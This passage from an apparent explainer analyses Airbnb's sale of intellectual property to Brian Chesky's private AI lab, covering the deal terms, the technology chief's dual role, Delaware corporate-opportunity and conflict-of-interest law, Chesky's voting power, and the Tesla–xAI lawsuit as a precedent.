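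Its value is hard to estimate even with full information. One method is to estimate the cost of recreating it. Fifteen engineers working for a year, at $500,000 each including overheads, would cost $7.5 million. But their code might be worthless if the project had failed, or worth far more if it gave a new lab a year's head start. Another method is to look at similar sales, but these are rare. Airbnb's purchase of GamePlanner.AI is a poor guide because Airbnb probably paid mostly for the people. A forecast of the lab's future income would be close to guesswork, since the lab has no product.

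Chesky stood to gain from a low price. If he owned the whole lab, each dollar off the price would save him a dollar there and cost him only about 12 cents through his one-eighth share of Airbnb. He probably owns less than the whole lab, because Al-Dahle has a stake, but he would still gain. That made him the wrong person to set the price for Airbnb, though it doesn't show that the price was low.

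Besides cash, the deal gave Airbnb a right to invest in the lab and a license to use some of its technology. A low cash price could be fair if those turn out to be valuable.

### The right to invest

Under the deal, Airbnb can invest in the lab's future funding rounds, in which the lab would sell new shares to investors, but it does not have to.

Suppose the lab raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, including the new money. The investors in that round would own 10% of the lab. If Airbnb put in $50 million, it would own 2.5%. That stake would be worth $250 million if the lab later reached a valuation of $10 billion without issuing more shares, and nothing if the lab failed. The right to invest is safer than a promise to invest because Airbnb can look at the lab's technology and its other investors before deciding.

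The right's value depends on terms Airbnb has not disclosed, including how much it can buy and at what price. If Airbnb has to pay the same price as everyone else, the right is useful mainly when a round is so popular that other investors can't get in. If Chesky keeps funding the lab himself, there may be no round for Airbnb to join for years.

Chesky, as the lab's owner, would also gain if Airbnb paid a high price for shares in the lab in a funding round. An outside investor who put in a large sum on the same terms would give Airbnb some assurance that the price was reasonable, but a round with only Chesky and Airbnb would have no such check.

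Airbnb could instead have asked for shares in exchange for its intellectual property. Cash was safer, since many start-ups fail. But if investors became as enthusiastic about Chesky's lab as they were about Hark, Airbnb might have to pay a very high price for a stake in a lab it had helped start.

An investment would also show up less in Airbnb's profits than running a lab would. Unlike researchers' salaries, shares in another company go on the balance sheet as an asset, so a small stake would usually reduce Airbnb's profit only if it lost value. Airbnb could therefore put a substantial sum into the lab without seriously undermining Chesky's February assurances about AI spending.

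### The license

Dina reported that Airbnb gets a license to use some of the lab's technology in its own business. The Information wrote more cautiously that an agreement "could allow" Airbnb to invest in the lab and license its technology. The license may therefore depend on a later decision or contract. The lab hasn't released anything, so there may be little to use yet.

Under the license, Airbnb could presumably put the lab's model into its app or its customer-service assistant, but could not resell it to other companies. The lab might, for instance, supply a small, fast model to replace Qwen, the Chinese model that drew the letter from Congress.

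Airbnb has not disclosed the price of the license, which could matter more than the $7.1 million. If Airbnb paid the lab $20 million a year, its fees would equal the $7.1 million payment in a little over four months, and it would then be a regular customer of its chief executive's company. If the license is free, it could be the best part of the deal for Airbnb.

It is also unclear whether competitors can buy the same technology. The lab would earn more if it could also sell to Booking.com and Expedia, but Airbnb would then gain no advantage over them, so Chesky would have to choose which of his two companies to favor.

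As with Qwen, Airbnb's control over the model also depends on where it runs. If the lab gives Airbnb a copy of the parameters, Airbnb can train the model further and perhaps keep it if the lab closes. If Airbnb can only send requests to the lab's computers, it will depend on the lab to keep the service running.

The license makes one of Ali's arguments from June more plausible. Ali described the lab partly as a hedge for Airbnb, because a more visual and collaborative AI interface could help set the company apart as its listings become less distinctive. The argument was weaker when Airbnb had no known right to use the private lab's work. With a license, Airbnb could benefit from such an interface if the lab builds one.

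### Al-Dahle's two jobs and the special committee

The least expected part of the disclosure was that Al-Dahle, Airbnb's technology chief, also works for the lab and holds a stake in it. Airbnb has not said how large the stake is, whether he paid for it, or how he divides his time.

A board would normally ask its technology chief what a piece of software is worth, or whether an outside company's model is good enough to use. Al-Dahle has a personal interest in both answers, because he gains if the lab buys cheaply from Airbnb and could also gain if Airbnb becomes a paying customer. He also runs the department that would lose an engineer if the lab hired one of Airbnb's best.

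It could also be unclear who owns new ideas. Companies generally own what their employees invent as part of their work, so if Al-Dahle thinks of a better way to generate a map for a group of travelers, both Airbnb and the lab might have a claim to it. Clear contracts can set the rules in advance, but someone still has to decide which job he was doing when he had the idea.

Airbnb addressed the overlap in one sentence that Dina quoted from the 10-Q. It said the two men's roles at the lab "do not change their duties and responsibilities to Airbnb." The sentence doesn't set a minimum number of hours or explain what happens when the two companies' interests conflict.

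A special committee of independent directors approved the deal under Airbnb's policy on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its insiders or firms they control. The committee's job was to represent Airbnb in place of Chesky, who had an interest on both sides. To do that well, it would have needed to get its own valuation, ask whether another buyer might pay more, and be willing to refuse. Its approval is better evidence of a fair price than the size of the payment, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the committee bargained, and Airbnb has published little about that. Nobody had yet proposed an investment by Airbnb, so the committee couldn't have judged the price of one, and Airbnb will presumably need a new approval to join a funding round.

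### What changed since June

Airbnb's disclosure answered some of the questions left by the first reports, but it covered the lab's ties to the company more than the lab's work.

| Subject | June reports | November reports | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Chesky was starting the lab | Chesky founded and controls it, and Al-Dahle has a stake | The size of each stake |
| Work | AI models, possibly with a focus on user interaction and design | Airbnb gave no details | The product and the research plan |
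| Management | Chesky would stay at Airbnb and not be the lab's chief executive | Al-Dahle works for both companies | Who runs the lab |
| Funding | Early stages, then a mix of personal and outside money | Chesky's own money so far | The budget and any future investors |
| Ties to Airbnb | A separate venture | A sale of intellectual property, a right to invest and a license | Which property, and the terms of the license |

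Airbnb did not confirm that the lab trains models or works on interfaces, so those claims still depend on anonymous sources cited by Ghaffary and colleagues.

Chesky could control the lab with less than half of its shares if his carried extra votes, as the founders' shares do at Airbnb. He also wouldn't need to be its chief executive, so the disclosure is consistent with the June reports that someone else would run it.

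The reports differ most on how the lab was funded. Ali's June account included outside investors, but The Information's November account did not. Dina attributed the claim that Chesky had funded the lab himself to a single source and noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

Both accounts can be true. Ali may have described a plan, while The Information reported what had happened by November. Chesky could also keep putting in his own money after other investors joined. Airbnb's right to take part in funding rounds suggests he has at least left room for outside funding, although lawyers often include such rights even when no round is planned. He may have dropped an earlier plan to raise money, or Ali's information may have been wrong.

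If The Information is right, the $7.1 million was Chesky's own money. It is the lab's only publicly confirmed spending, and it is too small to show whether he is planning a modest research group or something closer to Hark.

The lab's name is also uncertain. Airbnb did not give one. The topic tags on The Information's article include both "Kaboodle Labs" and "AI startup (unnamed)," but they also include Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and several other companies, so Kaboodle Labs could be another business that the article mentions rather than Chesky's lab.

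## Rules for a chief executive who also controls a private lab

The special committee approved one deal, but Airbnb and Chesky's lab will continue to have different interests, and Chesky has power over both. Airbnb is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a chief executive own another company and lets the two companies do business with each other. Chesky still owes Airbnb a duty of loyalty, which means he may not use his position there to benefit himself at the company's expense.

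### How the two companies' interests conflict

The most obvious conflict is over Chesky's time, because working at the lab leaves him less of it for Airbnb. Delaware law sets no minimum hours for a chief executive, so Airbnb's directors have to judge whether he is giving the company enough time.

Staff moves are harder to police. Suppose Airbnb's best interface engineer wants to work on AI full time. A chief executive would normally try to keep her with more money or a better project, but Chesky gains if she goes to his lab, and he could let her leave without having to recruit her.

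Chesky stood to gain from a low price when the lab bought Airbnb's intellectual property, and he would gain from a high price if Airbnb ever paid the lab for a license. He would also have a reason to prefer the lab's model over a cheaper one from Google.

The most difficult conflict is over who gets a promising project first. Suppose the team building Airbnb's travel agent found a good way for several people to rearrange one screen by talking. This would help families choose a house, and every online shop might want it too. Airbnb could develop the idea, sell it to the lab at full price, or drop it and leave the lab to think of something similar. Dropping it would involve no contract or payment, so a committee might have nothing to review.

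### Could Airbnb claim the lab?

Under Delaware's corporate opportunity doctrine, a director or officer may not personally take a business opportunity that belongs to the company unless the company has turned it down.

In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that made candy and ran soda fountains. He acquired a large stake in Pepsi-Cola for himself and his family's company, and used Loft's money, plant and employees to build Pepsi's business. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand the Pepsi shares to Loft.

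The same court reached the opposite result in *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996). Robert Broz owned a mobile-phone company and sat on the board of another, Cellular Information Systems. He bought a license to serve part of Michigan without formally offering it to that board. The court ruled for Broz because the seller had approached him through his own company, and Cellular Information Systems was short of money, had been selling licenses and hadn't wanted this one. The judges added that a director isn't required to make a formal offer to the board, but that doing so gives the director valuable protection.

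*Delaware Modernizes Corporate Opportunity and Conflict-of-Interest Law* (Glassman, 2025) lists the four factors from *Broz*. Courts weigh them together, and no single factor decides a case.

The first is whether the company could afford the opportunity. Airbnb could have paid for a small or medium-sized lab, though not one on the scale of Meta's. It earned $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina reported, and it approved up to $12 billion in share buybacks on the day it disclosed the deal.

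Courts then look at whether the opportunity is in the company's line of business. *Guth* interpreted this broadly, to include work that a company has the knowledge and ability to do and could naturally expand into. Chesky can point out that he had told investors since 2023 that Airbnb would leave model-making to others. A shareholder could reply that Airbnb employs AI specialists, is building a generative interface and owned something the lab was willing to buy. Much depends on what the lab makes, because a general voice model would be far from Airbnb's business but a visual assistant for choosing holiday homes would be very close to it.

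The third factor is whether the company had an interest in the opportunity or a reasonable expectation of getting it, as a company negotiating to buy a start-up would. Airbnb's statements about not building models favor Chesky too, although he made most of them himself. A judge would probably care more about what the independent directors knew and decided. Dina's account of the filing doesn't mention whether Chesky offered the idea to Airbnb's board before he started the lab.

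Finally, courts consider whether taking the opportunity would put the officer's interests in conflict with his duties. This factor favors Airbnb, because the lab may hire the same kinds of people as Airbnb, sell technology to Airbnb and perhaps sell it to Airbnb's competitors.

On these facts, a shareholder could argue that Chesky took a business from Airbnb, but the argument would be difficult because Airbnb had been telling the market for more than two years that it didn't want to be in that business. The argument would be stronger if the lab launched a product much like Airbnb's own travel agent.

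Guth's use of his employer's resources also counted heavily against him. Chesky's position is considerably better on this point because his lab paid Airbnb for certain expenses.

Such a case could involve much more than $7.1 million. Loft recovered the Pepsi shares themselves, so a court that ruled for Airbnb could order Chesky to give the company some or all of his stake in the lab.

### Has Airbnb waived its claim?

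Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has allowed a company to give up this kind of claim in advance. Rauterberg and Talley, in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, call the change a dramatic break with the tradition of treating that duty as mandatory. The power to do this is especially useful to investment firms, whose partners sit on several companies' boards and hear about many deals.

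Airbnb's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), its charter, contains no such waiver. It protects directors and officers from paying damages for breaches of duty "to the fullest extent permitted by law," but Delaware doesn't permit that protection for breaches of loyalty, which include taking a corporate opportunity.

The charter doesn't settle the question, though, because the Delaware Code also lets a company waive its interest "by action of its board of directors." Airbnb's board could have done this for Chesky's lab before he started it or as part of the November deal. Neither Dina nor the charter gives any sign of such a waiver, but a board resolution wouldn't necessarily appear in either.

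A waiver has to specify the opportunities, or categories of opportunities, it covers. A careful one for Chesky might leave general-purpose AI models to the lab and reserve for Airbnb anything designed mainly for booking travel. A waiver covering all his future AI projects would be riskier. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the court in a case involving the home-security company Alarm.com warned that very broad waivers may not be enforceable.

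With a clear division like this, Airbnb's engineers would know which ideas they could discuss with the lab, and the lab's investors would worry less that Airbnb might claim part of it.

### What the committee's approval protects

A different rule, section 144, covers deals between a company and its insiders. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) rewrote it in March 2025. If a deal meets one of the conditions below, a court can't use the insiders' conflict of interest as grounds to cancel it or award damages against them.

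| Route to protection | Deal with a director or officer | Deal with a controlling stockholder |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by directors | A majority of the disinterested directors, on the full board or a committee, approve it | A committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal approves it, by a majority of its disinterested directors |
| Approval by shareholders | A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders | The same, and the deal must depend on winning that vote |
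| Fairness | The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders | The same |

Stricter conditions apply to a controlling stockholder who takes a company private, but the November deal was nothing like that.

Under the committee route, the directors must know the important facts, including the insider's interest, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Airbnb's directors would have needed to know about Al-Dahle's stake as well as Chesky's. A committee that approves a controlling stockholder's deal needs at least two members, and the board must have determined that each one is disinterested.

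Under the statute, an interested person's vote for a director is not, by itself, evidence of bias. This matters because Chesky and his co-founders hold most of the votes, and critics can object that the directors who judge his deals owe them their seats. The statute also gives extra protection to directors of listed companies. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards, the director is presumed disinterested, and a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. According to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's business court has ruled that this presumption applies broadly, including outside section 144.

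The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law in February 2026 after shareholders challenged its constitutionality, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection For Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (2026). Airbnb and the lab therefore signed their deal under settled rules that are fairly generous to insiders who follow the right procedure.

The protection covers the deal the committee approved. It wouldn't automatically extend to a later investment in the lab or a new license fee. It also might not cover Chesky's decision to start the lab, which he made at least five months before the deal. If the committee also approved that decision, or the board waived Airbnb's claim, he would be much safer from a corporate opportunity suit.

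### Is Chesky a controlling stockholder?

Chesky's voting power determines which column of the table applies. A person is a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes or have the right to choose a majority of the board. A person with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if those votes and their managerial authority together give them as much power as a majority owner.

The one-third minimum in the 2025 law settled a long disagreement among Delaware judges about when someone without a majority of the votes controls a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) divides two decades of earlier rulings into two schools. Some judges looked at every source of a person's influence and could find control at fairly low levels of ownership, so a founder who closely manages his company might have counted as its controller with a stake well below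 one-third. Others concentrated on votes and in practice required about a third, which is the approach the 2025 law follows.

Chesky clearly has managerial authority, so the open question is his votes. He held about 66.8 million Airbnb shares at the end of 2025. If all of them carried 20 votes, he had about 1.34 billion votes. Airbnb's market value and share price in early December imply about 600 million shares in total. With *B* for the number of 20-vote shares, in millions, his fraction of the votes would be:

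*v* = (20 × 66.8) / (600 + 19*B*)

This equals one third when *B* is about 179 million. With 170 million such shares he would have about 35% of the votes, and with 190 million he would have about 32%. His percentage would be lower if some of his shares carried only one vote.

Chesky's voting percentage also changes over time. Under Airbnb's charter, a founder's 20-vote share becomes an ordinary share with one vote when the founder sells it to an outsider. Chesky's percentage therefore falls when he sells shares and rises when his co-founders, Joe Gebbia and Nathan Blecharczyk, sell theirs, so he could cross the one-third threshold without buying any.

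Chesky may not need to meet the threshold for a controlling stockholder alone. Two or more people count as a control group if an agreement or understanding between them gives them a controlling stockholder's power. Airbnb's three founders together hold a majority of the votes, and Law Insider's *Airbnb, Inc. Sample Contracts* includes an agreement among them that covers the shares each controls. Airbnb's charter also allows for voting agreements among the founders.

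That may make them a control group for this deal, depending on what they promised one another. A promise to vote together on everything would be strong evidence, but a promise only to keep each other on the board would be weaker, since nothing suggests that Gebbia or Blecharczyk has a stake in the lab.

Airbnb's directors could avoid the question by meeting the stricter standard. The term "special committee" suggests they tried to, because such committees usually have the power to negotiate and to refuse. Dina did not report who was on the committee or what powers the board gave it. If the committee could only say yes or no to terms Chesky had already set, its approval might not meet the standard for a controlling stockholder, and Chesky would then have to rely on the deal being fair.

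US securities rules require a public company to describe most deals over $120,000 with its executives in the proxy statement it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, so more information should come in 2027.

### Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI

The closest precedent is xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 while he was chief executive of Tesla. In June 2024 three Tesla shareholders, including a pension fund for bakers and Teamsters in Cleveland, sued Musk and Tesla's directors. They brought a derivative suit, meaning they sued on Tesla's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company.

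In their complaint, Tesla shareholders suing Musk over xAI called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company and divert talent and resources to it with his board's evident approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). They said at least 11 Tesla employees had left for xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. Airbnb co-founder Gebbia was a Tesla director at the time.

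The shareholders also made a corporate opportunity claim. They said Musk had tried to merge Tesla with OpenAI, failed, and then started an AI company for himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*, his side answered that they had failed to show Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in the opportunity. Chesky would probably make the same argument, and he has stronger evidence for it. He had repeatedly told investors that Airbnb would not make models, whereas the Tesla shareholders said that xAI competed directly with Tesla's own AI work.

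On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the case without deciding who was right, because a Tesla bylaw required such suits to go to Texas. Tesla had adopted the bylaw after moving its legal home there from Delaware in 2024. David wrote that she would not "second-guess Tesla stockholders' chosen forum," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). A month later, the investors asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

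The location matters because Texas now allows companies to restrict derivative suits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) described this change as giving Musk a "home court advantage." Airbnb's charter sends suits over breaches of duty to Delaware's Court of Chancery, so its shareholders have better access to a court than Tesla's do. That could change if Airbnb moved to another state, and the founders have enough votes to win an ordinary majority vote on a move. None of the reports about the lab suggests they plan one.

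While the suit was pending, Tesla invested in xAI, the lab that some of its shareholders thought should have belonged to Tesla from the start. Tesla disclosed in January 2026 that it had agreed to put in about $2 billion. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, has since acquired xAI, according to AllMind AI's *Tesla director pay lawsuit sees lawyer fees slashed by $100 million*.

Airbnb could follow a similar path, because the November deal gives it the right to invest in Chesky's lab. The main similarities between the two cases are that right, a chief executive who controls a private lab, and at least one important employee who is involved with both companies.

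The differences mostly favor Chesky. Musk ran xAI himself, while sources told several reporters, including Schaal, that Chesky would not be his lab's chief executive. Airbnb's independent directors approved a deal under which the lab paid for what it took and gave Airbnb rights in return. Al-Dahle's position is less reassuring. The Tesla suit was about employees who left for xAI, but Al-Dahle works for both companies and runs Airbnb's technology.

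In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Jeff Bezos had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI start-up for engineering and manufacturing with $6.2 billion in funding, some of it his own. Bezos had stopped running Amazon day to day in 2021, so he had far more time for a second company than Chesky, who still runs Airbnb. As Amazon's executive chairman, Bezos still owed a duty of loyalty to the company, which also develops AI.

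### What Airbnb's shareholders gain and lose

The case for the arrangement is that Airbnb gets some of the benefits of an AI lab without paying for one. Airbnb keeps its capital spending low, as Chesky promised investors, and Ali saw this as the main purpose of keeping the lab separate. Chesky loses his money if the lab fails, but Airbnb keeps the $7.1 million. Airbnb can also invest in the lab and use some of its technology if it succeeds.

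Letting Chesky run a separate lab may also benefit Airbnb's shareholders by keeping him as chief executive. He clearly wants to work on AI interfaces, and if the board had forbidden him to do so outside Airbnb, he might have been unhappy or left. No one has reported that he threatened to leave, so this is only a possible benefit.

The case against is that shareholders give up most of the profit if the lab does well. Suppose it costs $300 million and has a probability *p* of becoming worth $10 billion, and is otherwise worth nothing. If Airbnb owned it, the expected gain in millions of dollars would be:

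10,000*p* − 300

Airbnb would expect to gain $700 million if the lab had a 10% chance of success and to lose $200 million if it had a 1% chance, with break-even at 3%. Shareholders therefore have more reason to be annoyed that Chesky is doing this without them if they think he is likely to succeed. Those who consider the lab a vanity project should be glad that he is paying for it.

The right to invest recovers only part of that profit, since Airbnb may have to pay for whatever progress the lab has already made.

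The calculation also assumes that the lab would have the same chance of success inside Airbnb as outside it. The chance might be lower inside Airbnb if researchers wanted shares in a start-up or if other travel companies refused to buy technology from a competitor. But Airbnb's records of what millions of travelers looked at and booked might have given the lab an advantage.

Chesky's divided attention could matter more than any of this. Airbnb was worth about $109 billion in early December 2026. If it made the company worth 1% less, shareholders would lose about $1.1 billion, roughly 150 times what the lab paid. The loss would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe how Airbnb would have done with his full attention. So far there is no sign of neglect in Airbnb's growth, which in the third quarter was the fastest in more than three years.

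Chesky would bear a good part of such a loss himself. His Airbnb holding is worth around $12 billion, so a 1% fall would cost him about $120 million. His strong reason to keep Airbnb healthy protects other shareholders against serious neglect, but less well against smaller favors to the lab. He could gain from moving a good idea to the lab even if Airbnb lost more than the lab gained.

Most published opinion on the arrangement has come from travel and technology journalists rather than large investors or governance scholars. Ali called the lab a contradiction because Chesky had built his whole story for investors on not building models, but he did not accuse Chesky of breaking a rule. Dina mentioned no shareholder objections or lawsuit, though it is early to conclude much from that, since Tesla shareholders sued about a year after Musk founded xAI.

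Airbnb shareholders who dislike the arrangement can't outvote the founders, but they can ask to see how the committee reached its decision. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state also rewrote in 2025, allows a shareholder with a proper purpose to inspect board and committee minutes, the materials directors received and the directors' questionnaires about their independence. The shareholder has to describe the purpose and the records in reasonable detail, and Airbnb can black out unrelated passages. The records would probably show whether the committee got its own valuation and bargained over the price.
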